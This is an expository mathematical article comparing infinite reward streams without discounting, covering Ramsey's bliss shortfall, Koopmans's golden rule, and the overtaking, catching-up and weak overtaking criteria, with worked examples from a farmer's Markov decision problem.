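# Comparing infinite reward streams without discounting: overtaking, catching-up and total reward

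## Why an undiscounted infinite sum does not rank reward streams

Many decisions have no fixed last date. A government setting savings policy acts for generations without a known end, and a controller may run a power plant for as long as anyone maintains the plant. Each plan produces a sequence of rewards, one for each date, so choosing between plans means deciding which sequence is better. The usual method multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with its delay and then adds the results, which favors early rewards over late ones. Economists and, later, mathematicians working on sequential decisions have wanted a method without that preference. The obvious alternative, adding the rewards with equal weight, fails in several ways.

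### Streams, policies and partial sums

A reward stream is a sequence u = (u_1, u_2, u_3, ...), where u_t is the reward at date t. Suppose a farmer's old field yields 1 unit every year. In any year, the farmer can instead clear a new field, which yields nothing that year and 2 units every year after. Never clearing produces the stream (1, 1, 1, ...), and clearing in the first year produces (0, 2, 2, 2, ...).

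The farmer's problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. There are two states, Old and New. In Old the farmer can stay or clear, and in New the farmer can only stay. All the probabilities here are 0 or 1, but if clearing failed one time in ten, the problem would still be an MDP, and u_t would stand for the expected reward at date t.

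A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may depend on the whole history and may randomise. A stationary policy chooses the action using only the current state. "Clear whenever the field is Old" is stationary, but "stay for nine years, then clear" is not, because it depends on the date.

The partial sum of a stream is its total over the first T dates. It is T for never clearing and 2(T − 1) for clearing at once. The second minus the first is the partial-sum difference D_T = T − 2, which is −1 after one year, 0 after two and positive from then on. Any finite list of numbers has a total, so the problem arises only when T goes to infinity.

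### What a discount factor below 1 buys

Discounting multiplies each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so a stream is worth u_1 + γu_2 + γ²u_3 + .... A constant stream of 1s is then worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, no discounted total exceeds r_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value. Every bounded stream therefore has a finite total, and any two of them can be compared. Rewards far in the future also add little to the total. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) bounds the contribution of everything after the first τ steps by γ^τ · r_max/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the farmer gets 10 from never clearing and 0.9 × 20 = 18 from clearing at once.

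Discounting also makes the best policy easy to compute. The Bellman update starts from a guess at the value of each state and replaces it with the largest available value of immediate reward plus γ times the guess for the next state. For the farmer, the new value of New is 2 + γ·v(New), and the new value of Old is the larger of 1 + γ·v(Old) and 0 + γ·v(New). Starting from zero with γ = 0.9, the guesses for New are 2, 3.8 and 5.42 after three updates and approach 20, while those for Old are 1, 1.9 and 3.42 and approach 18. On the second update, staying looks better than clearing, by 1.9 to 1.8, but on the third, clearing is better, by 3.42 to 2.71. The largest error across the two states shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each update, from 20 to 18, 16.2 and 14.58.

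Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a short proof that errors always shrink like this under a fixed policy and notes that the same argument covers the update that picks the best action. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. When both are updated, the immediate rewards for any given action are the same and cancel, which leaves γ times an average of differences that are each at most d. Picking the best action cannot widen the gap, so the updated guesses differ by at most γd. An operation with this property is called a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, here the optimal value, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that reaching an error of ε takes no more than 1/(1 − γ) times the logarithm of the initial error divided by ε. Getting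 the farmer's values within 0.01 takes at most about 76 updates at γ = 0.9 and about 990 at γ = 0.99, so a higher γ can require many more updates even before it reaches 1.

The third benefit of discounting is what Grand-Clément calls the "fundamental theorem of MDPs". If there are finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy without randomisation is optimal from every starting state, even among policies that depend on the whole history. The proof starts with any policy, follows it for H + 1 periods, and then adds the optimal value of the state reached, multiplied by γ^(H+1). The expected total is never more than the optimal value of the starting state. The added term vanishes as H grows, so the policy's own infinite total has the same upper bound. With γ = 1 the factor γ^(H+1) stays at 1, so this argument no longer works.

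### Why anyone would want γ = 1

The discount factor γ sometimes describes a real feature of the environment, and Dewanto and Gallagher list interest rates and the risk of termination as examples. If a process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, whatever the agent does, then the expected undiscounted total up to the stopping time equals the discounted total. A planner with no time preference can therefore have a good reason to discount.

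Where nothing of this sort is going on, γ serves only to keep sums finite, and no fact about the farm determines its value. That value can still decide which stream ranks higher. Suppose clearing the field costs 1,000 in the first year, which gives the stream (−1000, 2, 2, ...). Its total catches up with that of (1, 1, 1, ...) after 1,002 years and then pulls ahead by 1 each year. The discounted totals favour clearing only if γ exceeds 1001/1002, or about 0.999002. They favour not clearing at γ = 0.99 and, by a small margin, even at 0.999.

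When the rewards stand for the welfare of successive generations, the objection to discounting becomes a moral one, as it was for the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928. A similar objection arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns a policy from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) calls it questionable to prioritise events by the order in which they occur when the horizon is truly infinite. It also cites the argument in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook that the discount factor γ should be removed from the problem definition.

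### Where the plain sum breaks down

With γ = 1, the streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) have partial sums T and 2T. Both grow without bound, so both totals are infinite. If two infinite totals count as a tie, the second stream is no better than the first, even though its reward is larger at every date. Dewanto and Gallagher instead say that an infinite limit does not exist and allow no comparison that involves one, which leaves the two streams unranked. The farmer's two policies also have infinite totals, so neither convention shows which policy is better.

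The computation also fails at γ = 1. The equation for the new field becomes v(New) = 2 + v(New), which no finite number satisfies, and the updated guesses grow without limit (2, 4, 6, ...). Adding a constant to every guess adds the same constant to every updated guess, so a constant error never shrinks.

An undiscounted sum can also be undefined without being infinite. The stream (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) has partial sums 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which stay bounded but do not converge. Grouping the rewards as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + ... gives 0, while 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + ... gives 1. The discounted total is 1/(1 + γ), which tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1. Some averaged criteria also assign the stream the value 1/2, but this is not a sum in the ordinary sense.

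Even when an infinite sum is finite, it can depend on the order of the rewards. The rewards 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, ... add up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Suppose the same rewards arrive in a different order, with two negative ones after each positive one: 1, −1/2, −1/4, 1/3, −1/6, −1/8, ... Combining each positive reward with the negative one immediately after it leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + ..., which is half the original series, so the total is now about 0.347. This can happen because the series is conditionally convergent, meaning that it converges only because its positive and negative terms partly cancel. Changing the dates of finitely many rewards leaves the total the same, but moving infinitely many can change it. Anyone who holds that dates are irrelevant therefore has to explain why rescheduling the rewards should halve the value of a plan.

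Streams without a finite undiscounted total are common in practice. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) includes a lemma showing that if the total is finite under every policy, the reward must be zero in every recurrent state, meaning every state to which the process keeps returning. A plant that earns a steady profit violates this condition. Problems whose rewards all have one sign, the positive and negative models, avoid some of the difficulty because their partial sums move in only one direction.

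### Lower and upper limits

A sequence that has no limit still has a lower limit and an upper limit. The lower limit is the highest level that the sequence eventually stays above, give or take an arbitrarily small margin. It is the limit, as n grows, of the greatest lower bound of the terms after the first n. Discarding more terms can only raise that bound or leave it unchanged, so the lower limit always exists if +∞ and −∞ are allowed as values. The upper limit is the lowest level that the sequence eventually stays below, again up to an arbitrarily small margin. The two are equal exactly when the sequence has an ordinary limit or tends to +∞ or −∞.

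The partial sums 1, 0, 1, 0, ... have lower limit 0 and upper limit 1. For the farmer's D_T = T − 2, both limits are +∞. The sequence −1, −1/2, −1/3, ... has lower limit 0 although every term is negative, so a sequence can have a lower limit of at least 0 without ever reaching 0.

Changing finitely many terms of a sequence does not affect its lower or upper limit, but changing a single reward shifts every partial sum from that reward onward. For example, subtracting 1,000 from u_1 lowers each finite limit of the partial sums by 1,000.

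### The long-run average and what it misses

The simplest way to handle a growing total is to divide it by the number of steps, T. The limit of this ratio as T grows is the stream's gain, or long-run average reward per step. The gain ranks the farmer's options sensibly, with 2 for clearing and 1 for staying, and it is 0 for the alternating stream. *Persistent-Transient Policy Evaluation for Markov Chains via Minimal Peripheral Quotients* (2026) notes that the limit exists for every finite Markov chain, the kind of process that a stationary policy produces in a finite MDP.

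The long-run average reward, or gain, may not exist if a policy's actions depend on the time step. For example, such a policy could produce rewards in blocks of doubling length: a single 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. The running average then oscillates forever, with lower limit 1/3 and upper limit 2/3, so it does not converge.

The bigger defect is that the gain, even when it exists, does not reflect some losses. The stream (−1000, 1, 1, 1, ...) has partial sum T − 1001 and running average 1 − 1001/T, which tends to 1. Its gain is therefore the same as that of (1, 1, 1, ...), despite a loss of 1,001 units, and would be the same if the loss were a billion. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) reports the standard criticism that improvements in any finite number of periods count for nothing. Some infinite losses also have no effect on the gain.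 If a stream loses 1 unit at dates 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the total loss grows without bound, but the loss per step is only about 1/√T and tends to zero.

The gain cannot separate good policies from bad ones in tasks that end. A game or a maze is often modelled with a final state that gives reward 0 forever, and Dewanto and Gallagher point out that every stationary policy then has gain 0.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note a further problem in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, that the gain can jump when the policy changes only slightly. For example, a farmer who clears the old field with probability p each year will eventually clear it if p is above 0, so the gain is 2. At p = 0 the gain drops to 1. A farmer with p = 0.000001 waits a million years on average but has the same gain as one who clears the field at once.

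### Three demands on any replacement

These failures suggest what to ask of a criterion that treats all dates alike.

- **Sensitivity to finite differences.** A gain or loss confined to finitely many dates should count. In Jonsson's axioms the minimal form is that raising the reward at one date and lowering none makes a stream strictly better. The gain violates even this.
- **Ability to compare.** Given two streams, the criterion should rank one above the other or declare them equally good. One can ask this of all bounded streams, or only of those that stationary policies generate, which is a much milder request.
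- **Existence of a best policy.** In a finite MDP there should be some policy that is at least as good as every rival from every starting state.

Comparability of every pair of plans and the existence of a best plan are separate properties, and neither implies the other. Suppose stopping at date t earns a prize of 1 − 1/t and never stopping earns nothing. Every pair of plans is comparable, but no plan is best, because stopping a day later always earns a larger prize. Conversely, one plan may beat all the others even though the others cannot be compared with one another.

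Discounting meets all three demands for bounded rewards in a finite MDP, but it introduces a time preference. Among stationary policies, the gain meets the second and third demands but fails the first, sensitivity. The most natural way to restore sensitivity is overtaking, which prefers the plan whose partial sum eventually stays ahead, but it can fail the third demand. Jonsson calls the average-reward criterion unselective and the overtaking criterion overselective, because some quite simple MDPs have no overtaking-optimal policy.

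## Ramsey and Koopmans: measuring the shortfall from a best state

An early way around the infinite total came from a question about national saving. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a country should save if every future generation counts equally. Saving lowers consumption today but adds to the country's capital (its machines, buildings and other productive goods), which raises later income. Because the country has no last generation, it weighs a loss now against a benefit that never ends.

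### The problem and the refusal to discount

Ramsey treated time as continuous, so integrals replace sums. Let k be the country's capital, f(k) the income it produces and c the rate of consumption. Whatever the country does not consume adds to its capital, so the rate of saving is dk/dt = f(k) − c. Consumption at rate c produces utility at rate U(c), and the marginal utility U′(c) falls as c rises. Ramsey also let the country choose how much to work and subtracted the unpleasantness of labour from U. Labour is constant below, which does not change the form of his answer.

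Ramsey makes strong assumptions. The community lasts forever, its population and tastes stay the same, and utilities at different dates add up. Inventions come only as a by-product of accumulation. No disaster destroys the capital, and no later generation squanders it.

Ramsey also gave every date the same weight. He called the discounting of later enjoyments a practice that is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination", and he offered no further argument. He accepted that anyone who can lend at interest should prefer a pound now to a pound next year, but he rejected the idea that the same utility matters less because it comes later.

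In *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, the Yale economist Tjalling Koopmans (1965) describes a school, represented by Peter Bauer, that favours whatever balance between generations results from the saving decisions of people now alive. Maurice Allais held instead that the balance is an ethical or political problem, and that the market outcome has no special moral authority.

### Counting what is missing

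Many saving plans have the same infinite total utility, so Ramsey added up how far each plan falls short of B, the highest rate of utility that the economy can reach or approach. He called this rate bliss. A country might reach it because extra capital no longer adds to income or leisure, or because people have all they could want. Utility might also approach B as capital grows but never reach it. Ramsey dismissed the possibility that utility rises to infinity because he thought economic causes alone can provide only a finite rate of enjoyment.

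The best plan then minimises the shortfall, ∫(B − U) dt, over all future time. A plan's total utility over the first T years is B·T minus its shortfall over those years. B·T grows without bound, but it is the same for every plan, so it cancels when plans are compared. The shortfall can stay finite if utility approaches B quickly enough.

In the farmer's problem the highest sustainable yield is 2, so B = 2. Clearing the field in the first year gives a shortfall of 2 that year and none afterwards, so the total is 2. A farmer who waits until year n to clear falls short by 1 in each of the first n − 1 years and by 2 in year n, a total of n + 1. Never clearing gives an infinite shortfall. Ranking the plans by total shortfall therefore gives a sensible order, with clearing at once in first place.

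Since U never exceeds B, the running shortfall never decreases, so it either converges or goes to infinity. It cannot oscillate as the partial sums of (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) do. *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Attanasio, 2015) quotes Koopmans, who later called the method an "ingenious mathematical device" for getting around a utility integral that does not converge.

### Deriving the saving rule

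Ramsey's shortest proof replaces time with capital as the variable of integration. Along the best path capital keeps rising until the country reaches bliss, so each level of capital occurs once, and dt = dk/(f(k) − c). The shortfall becomes

∫ (B − U(c)) / (f(k) − c) dk,

where k runs from today's capital up to the level at which bliss is attainable, which may be infinite. The fraction inside the integral is the shortfall suffered per unit of capital gained. Consumption at one level of capital no longer affects the fraction at any other level, so the planner can minimise the fraction separately at each k. Setting its derivative with respect to c equal to zero gives

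−U′(c)/(f(k) − c) + (B − U(c))/(f(k) − c)² = 0,

and multiplying through by (f(k) − c)² gives Ramsey's rule:

(f(k) − c) · U′(c) = B − U(c).

The rate of saving times the marginal utility of consumption equals bliss minus current utility.

John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a way to reach the same result without calculus. Suppose the country saves z pounds a year and considers spending one pound more. The gain is U′(c). Saving one pound less delays the whole approach to bliss by 1/z of a year, so the country spends 1/z of a year longer at its present utility and 1/z of a year less at bliss. The loss is (B − U)/z. At the best rate of saving, the gain equals the loss, which gives the rule again. The argument assumes that delay is not a loss in itself, and Ramsey noted that it fails once the planner discounts.

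Ramsey also derived the rule by comparing consumption at one moment with consumption a moment later. This comparison implies that marginal utility falls at a proportional rate equal to the interest rate, and integrating that condition gives an equation of the same form with an unknown constant K in place of B. With an infinite horizon, K equals B. For a person who lives a fixed number of years, K is smaller than B and saving is lower.

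### A case with an exact solution

If U(c) = B − 1/c, utility rises with consumption and approaches B without reaching it. Marginal utility is 1/c² and the distance from bliss is 1/c, so the rule becomes saving/c² = 1/c. Saving therefore equals consumption, and the country should save half its income, whatever the interest rate.

Now let capital earn a constant return r, so that income is rk, of which the country consumes half and saves half. Capital, income and consumption therefore all grow at the rate r/2. The shortfall 1/c shrinks at the same rate, and its integral converges to 4/(r²k₀), where k₀ is the initial capital.

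With r = 5% and k₀ = 1,000, income starts at 50 and consumption at 25. Consumption grows by 2.5% a year and doubles about every 28 years. The shortfall starts at 1/25 = 0.04 a year and adds up to 0.04/0.025 = 1.6 over all time. If the country instead saves a constant share s of income, the total shortfall is 0.4/(s(1 − s)), which is about 2.1 when s = 1/4 and 4.4 when s = 1/10. The total is infinite if the country saves nothing, because it never gets closer to bliss.

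If r doubles to 10%, the best share is still one half. A higher return makes each pound saved more productive, but it also makes later generations richer and so reduces the value of adding to their consumption. With this utility function the two effects cancel exactly. Ramsey thought the most remarkable feature of his rule was that the interest rate does not appear in it. The production function f matters only because it determines the level of bliss.

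The result depends on the zero discount rate. Suppose marginal utility is proportional to c^(−α) with α above 1, as in the example, where α = 2. Without discounting, the planner saves a share 1/α of income. If the planner discounts utility at a rate ρ below the interest rate r, the share becomes (1 − ρ/r)/α, which depends on r. At α = 2 and r = 5%, the planner saves 50% of income without discounting, 40% with a discount rate of 1% a year, and 30% with a rate of 2%.

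### Ramsey's family on £500 a year

Ramsey illustrated the rule with made-up utility levels for a family at different annual incomes.

| Annual income | Total utility |
|---|---|
| £150 | 2 |
| £200 | 3 |
| £300 | 4 |
| £500 | 5 |
| £1,000 | 6 |
| £2,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 8 (bliss) |

Ramsey concluded that a family earning £500 should save about £300 and live on £200. At £200 its utility is 3, which is 5 below bliss. Ramsey fitted a parabola to the lowest three entries and found a marginal utility of 1/60 per pound at £200, and 300 × 1/60 = 5, as the rule requires. If the family spent £300 and saved £200, it would be 4 below bliss, but its marginal utility would be at most 1/100, so saving times marginal utility would be at most 2. The family should then save more, because it would lose more utility by delaying bliss than it would gain from the extra spending.

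Ramsey admitted that this rate of saving is far above what anyone would normally suggest. The amount saved depends only modestly on the level of bliss in the table. With the same parabola, lowering bliss from 8 to 7 reduces saving to about £274, and raising it to 9 increases saving to about £324.

Ramsey also considered what his assumptions leave out. Population growth is a reason to save more. Future inventions might raise the level of bliss, which favours saving, or make income easier to earn, which favours spending. He thought the most serious omission was the possibility that wars and earthquakes will destroy what people have saved. A very low interest rate does not adequately represent this risk, because they destroy the principal as well as the interest.

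### The golden rule in place of bliss

Ramsey's population is constant, and his country is heading for a state in which either consumers or the productive system can use nothing more. Koopmans wanted a reference level that people could more easily imagine. He assumed that population and labour force grow together at a constant rate n, and he measured everything per worker. If k is now capital per worker, keeping it constant takes investment of nk to equip the new workers, so

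dk/dt = f(k) − nk − c.

A country that holds k constant for ever can consume f(k) − nk per worker. The golden rule is the steady state in which this amount is largest, where the marginal product of capital, f′(k), equals n. Several economists, including Edmund Phelps, Joan Robinson and Allais, had worked this out independently in the preceding years.

For example, let f(k) = √k and n = 2%. Sustainable consumption per worker is √k − 0.02k, which peaks at k = 625, where half of the output of 25 equips new workers and the other half can be consumed. At k = 400, sustainable consumption is only 12. It is also 12 at k = 900, because maintaining capital per worker takes 18 of the 30 units of output. Capital beyond the golden-rule level therefore lowers sustainable consumption, even though consumers would still prefer to consume more.

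Koopmans measures each path by the integral of U(c) − U(ĉ), where ĉ is golden-rule consumption. This difference can be positive for a while, because a country can consume more than ĉ by running down its capital. In Ramsey's model, by contrast, utility can never exceed bliss. Koopmans proves that the accumulated gain still has a single finite upper bound for all feasible paths and all horizons.

Because marginal utility is decreasing, U(c) − U(ĉ) is at most U′(ĉ)(c − ĉ). Consumption can exceed ĉ by no more than the rate at which capital per worker is falling. The accumulated gain in utility can therefore never exceed U′(ĉ) times the initial capital per worker.

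Koopmans also proves that the integral up to date T either converges to a finite number or goes to minus infinity as T grows. He calls a path eligible in the first case and ineligible in the second. Every eligible path is better than every ineligible one, and the best eligible path is the one with the largest limit. Eligible paths always exist in his model, because a country with too little capital can cut consumption for a finite period until it reaches the golden rule and then stay there, and a country with too much can stop net investment until the golden-rule stock has grown to match its own. For each initial level of capital, Koopmans finds exactly one optimal path, along which capital per worker moves steadily toward the golden-rule level.

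### Why the discount rate cannot be negative

Koopmans then found that an optimal path exists when the discount rate ρ is zero or positive, but not when it is negative. At a positive rate, the path leads to a steady state where f′(k) = n + ρ, with less capital than at ρ = 0. In the example with f(k) = √k, discounting at 3% a year brings the country to k = 100 and consumption of 8, compared with 12.5 at ρ = 0.

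A negative rate gives later utility more weight than earlier utility. To see why it fails, suppose the country is at the golden rule and each person gives up a little consumption, which slightly raises capital per worker. The extra capital produces extra output at the rate n, which is just enough to equip new workers at the higher level. The extra capital per worker therefore stays constant, and Koopmans concludes that any later generation can consume as much extra per head as the first generation gave up.

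With ρ = 0 this exchange gains nothing. If the weights instead grow by 1% a year, a unit consumed after 70 years counts about twice as much as the unit given up, and after 140 years about four times as much. The planner can always do better by consuming the addition later, but never consuming it wastes the sacrifice. Koopmans proves that, from every starting point in his model, for any attainable path and any number N, another attainable path is eventually ahead by more than N and stays ahead.

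A planner who counts each person equally unintentionally favours later generations, because they are larger and their total weight grows at the population growth rate n. In the per-worker model this amounts to a discount rate of −n, and Koopmans concludes that no optimal path exists. A planner can restore one only by discounting individuals' welfare according to when they live, at a rate of n or more. If n is 2% and the planner discounts at that rate, a person living 35 years from now counts about half as much as a person living today.

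This amounts to giving each generation equal weight, since each member of a generation twice as large gets half the weight. Koopmans's neutrality toward time therefore holds between generations, not between persons. He wrote that he adopted the per-capita convention "tentatively and arbitrarily". The conflict led him to suggest that an endless future sets "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". It arises because the population grows without end. An infinite number of people is not enough to cause it, since Ramsey's constant population also adds up to infinitely many people over time.

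In the discussion of his paper, Koopmans explained that the finding covered only sums of per-capita utility discounted at a constant rate, and that the question remained open for more general utility functions.

### When the device fails

Ramsey's method needs a finite best level, and some economies have none. Suppose capital earns a constant return of 5% and U(c) is the logarithm of c, which has no upper bound. After about year 89, a country that saves 60% of its income has a higher total utility than one that saves 50%, and a country that saves 70% later passes both. Any higher share below 100% eventually gives a higher total, but saving everything leaves nothing to consume, so no constant share is best. Koopmans notes that Jan Tinbergen and Sukhamoy Chakravarty had already met this difficulty in a model with a zero discount rate and constant returns to capital alone.

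The planner also has to know the reference level exactly. If the farmer sets it at 3 instead of 2, every plan has an infinite shortfall. If he sets it at 1.5, every plan that eventually clears the field has an infinite surplus, so clearing at once ties with clearing in a thousand years. The right level may be hard to identify even in a growth model. Michio Morishima, commenting on Koopmans's paper, pointed out that if population growth depends on consumption, an economy can have several golden-rule paths, which the planner must then compare.

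Finally, a plan can approach the best level and still have an infinite total shortfall if it does so too slowly. Ramsey argued in a footnote that a country can always approach bliss by saving a small sum of 1/n in year n, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite limit and so capital grows without bound. With U(c) = B − 1/c and a constant return on capital, however, consumption under this plan rises only about as fast as the logarithm of n. Utility then approaches B so slowly that the total shortfall is infinite.

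Such a plan causes no problem for the method as long as some other plan has a finite shortfall. But suppose consumption is at most 1 in the first year and can rise by at most one unit a year. The plan that rises as fast as possible has a shortfall of 1/t in year t, and a plan with half as much consumption has a shortfall of 2/t. Both shortfalls add up to infinity, as does that of every other plan, so the method ranks all plans equally even though the first provides twice as much consumption as the second every year. After T years, the first plan's partial sum exceeds the second's by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T, whatever the value of B.

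## Overtaking, catching-up and weak overtaking defined and told apart

In the 1960s several economists proposed ranking plans by comparing partial sums. They added up each plan's utility over the first T dates, for every T, and asked which plan was eventually ahead. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (1965), in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon*, applied the idea to capital accumulation, and Hiroshi Atsumi published a similar proposal the same year. David Gale proposed a more lenient version in 1967, and William Brock derived a ranking of this type from axioms in 1970.

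### Three tests on the partial-sum difference

Here D_T is again the partial-sum difference, u's total minus v's. There are three common ways to make "ahead in the end" precise.

- Overtaking in von Weizsäcker's sense: u is at least as good as v if D_T is at least 0 at every date from some date on.
- Catching-up: u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of D_T is at least 0.
- Weak overtaking: u weakly overtakes v if the upper limit of D_T is at least 0.

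In *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (2018), Jonsson and Voorneveld trace the first test to von Weizsäcker and the second to Gale. In *Optimality Criteria for Deterministic Discrete-Time Infinite Horizon Optimization*, Schochetman and Smith trace the third to Brock's work on growth and Hubert Halkin's work in control theory, the study of how to steer a system over time.

Belyakov (2015), in *Necessary Conditions for Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems Revisited*, states the catching-up and weak overtaking tests without taking limits, using any tolerance ε > 0. If u catches up with v, then for each ε there is a date after which u never trails by more than ε. If u only weakly overtakes v, it may trail by more than ε most of the time, but there are always later dates when it does not.

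A stream that passes the first test also passes the second, and a stream that passes the second also passes the third. Reversing the roles of u and v changes the sign of D_T, so v catches up with u exactly when the upper limit of D_T is at most 0. Under catching-up there are therefore four possible outcomes:

- u is strictly better if the lower limit is at least 0 and the upper limit is above 0.
- v is strictly better if the upper limit is at most 0 and the lower limit is below 0.
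- The streams tie if D_T converges to 0.
- The streams are incomparable if the lower limit is below 0 and the upper limit is above 0.

Catching-up is transitive. If u catches up with v and v catches up with w, then u catches up with w, because its lead over w is the sum of the other two leads. Weak overtaking is not transitive. The stream (−2, 0, 0, ...) weakly overtakes (−2, 2, −2, 2, ...), since their totals are equal at every odd date. The second stream weakly overtakes (0, 0, 0, ...), since their totals are equal at every even date. But (−2, 0, 0, ...) is always 2 behind (0, 0, 0, ...). Weak overtaking is therefore useful for testing one plan against its rivals, but it does not rank streams consistently.

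### Three pairs of streams

| u | v | D_1, D_2, D_3, D_4 | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) | (0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | (1/2, 1, 0, 1, ...) | 1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, both streams add up to 1, but v's total arrives in instalments and some of it is always outstanding. D_T is positive at every date, so u is strictly better by von Weizsäcker's test. D_T also shrinks to 0, so the streams tie under catching-up. A planner who does not care when rewards arrive should rank them equally, as catching-up does, because their totals are the same. Jonsson and Voorneveld give a general version of this example. If any stream of positive rewards with a finite total is delayed by one date, its total is unchanged, but the original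 is strictly better by von Weizsäcker's test.

In the second row, u is ahead by 1 at odd dates and level at even dates, so it is strictly better under both overtaking and catching-up. The other stream does not catch up with u, because it is 1 behind at every odd date, but it does weakly overtake u, because the two are level at every even date.

Weak overtaking also allows much larger deficits. Schochetman and Smith compare a plan that costs 1 in every period with one that costs 2 in period 1, 4 in period 3, 8 in period 7, 16 in period 15 and so on, and nothing in other periods. The second plan's total cost is never lower than the first's. The totals are equal in periods 2, 6 and 14, just before each new payment, and one period later the second plan is behind by 3, 7 and 15. It weakly overtakes the first plan even though its deficits grow without bound.

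In the third row, the lead changes hands at every date and is always the same size. Neither stream catches up with the other, so they are incomparable, although each weakly overtakes the other. The stream v is u delayed by one date, with a reward of 1/2 inserted at the start. Jonsson and Voorneveld compare the two streams for any inserted reward c. D_T is then 1 − c at odd dates and −c at even dates, so u is strictly better if c is 0 or less, and v is strictly better if c is 1 or more. For every c in between, the streams are incomparable under catching-up. Raising c from 0 to 0.01 therefore removes the preference for u, but v is not preferred until c reaches 1.

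### Best plans and unbeaten plans

An optimal plan can be defined either as one that is at least as good as every rival or as one that no rival beats. The two definitions give the same optimal plans if every pair of plans is comparable, but they can differ if some pairs are not. Suppose a planner can choose only between the two streams in the third row. Neither is at least as good as the other, so neither is optimal in the first sense, but both are optimal in the second because neither is strictly better.

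Under the first definition, a plan is overtaking-optimal if it catches up with every rival. It is weakly overtaking-optimal if it weakly overtakes every rival, which means that no rival stays ahead for good by a fixed amount. Jonsson reports that studies of economic growth have often used the second definition, under which no rival may be strictly better, and that this definition is closely related to weak overtaking. The two can still disagree. If the only options are the streams in the second row, then (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is weakly overtaking-optimal but fails the second definition, because its rival is strictly better under catching-up.

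*On the Euler Equation and the Transversality Condition of Overtaking Optimal Solution* (Hosoya, 2019) defines both kinds of optimality as being beaten by no rival, but with different criteria for being beaten. A plan is overtaking-optimal if no rival's lead over it has a positive upper limit, and weakly overtaking-optimal if no rival's lead over it has a positive lower limit.

Belyakov gives an example of a physical system that can produce the difference. A controller pushes a weight on a spring with a force between −1 and 1. The total reward up to time T is the position of the weight at T plus b times the force accumulated so far. Suppose one plan pushes at full force throughout, and another does the same except for a brief pause at time τ, which removes a small amount m of accumulated force. The first plan is ahead by about m(b + sin(T − τ)). The sine term appears because the pause changes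 the weight's oscillation, and without friction the change never dies out.

If b is at least 1, this lead never falls below 0, and Belyakov finds that full force is overtaking-optimal. If b = 1/2, the lead swings between −m/2 and 3m/2 forever, so full force does not catch up with its rival. It is still weakly overtaking-optimal, because no rival can accumulate more force. A rival could stay ahead only by keeping its weight further out permanently, and the spring always closes that gap.

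### Conflicting names

Writers use the word "overtaking" for all three tests. Hosoya warns that economists sometimes say "catching-up optimality" for what he calls overtaking optimality, and then "overtaking optimality" for what he calls weak overtaking optimality. Sources also disagree about which test is von Weizsäcker's. Jonsson and Voorneveld attach his name to the test that requires D_T to be at least 0 from some date on, while Schochetman and Smith report that he introduced the lower-limit test and called it catching up.

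| Condition on D_T | Name used here | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0 from some date on | Von Weizsäcker's overtaking | "Overtaking" in Jonsson and Voorneveld |
| Lower limit at least 0 | Catching-up; a plan that satisfies it against every rival is overtaking-optimal | "Overtaking" in Schochetman and Smith, Jonsson, Hosoya and Belyakov |
| Upper limit at least 0 | Weak overtaking; a plan that satisfies it against every rival is weakly overtaking-optimal | "Sporadically catching up"; "overtaking" among some economists |

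A proof that an "overtaking optimal" path exists may establish the lower-limit condition or only the weaker upper-limit one.

### What catching-up gets right

If u is at least as large as v at every date and larger at one, D_T never decreases and eventually stays above some positive number, so catching-up ranks u strictly above v. It therefore ranks (1, 1, 1, ...) above (−1000, 1, 1, ...), although their gains (long-run average rewards) are equal. If two streams differ at only finitely many dates, D_T eventually equals the sum of the differences, and the sign of that sum decides the ranking.

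Catching-up also agrees with the ordinary sum when the totals of u and v are finite, because D_T then converges to the difference between them. Schochetman and Smith prove that when no period has a negative cost and at least one plan has a finite total cost, the plans with the lowest total cost are the same as the overtaking-optimal plans and the weakly overtaking-optimal plans. Von Weizsäcker's test does not always agree with the sum, as the first pair of streams shows.

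The totals need not be finite, as long as D_T converges. In Ramsey's setting, D_T converges to the shortfall of v minus the shortfall of u whenever both shortfalls are finite, so catching-up ranks the plans as Ramsey does. A farmer who clears the field at once is eventually n − 1 ahead of one who clears it in year n, which is also the difference between their shortfalls. Catching-up can still rank plans when both shortfalls are infinite but one plan's lead grows steadily, and it doesn't require knowing the level of bliss.

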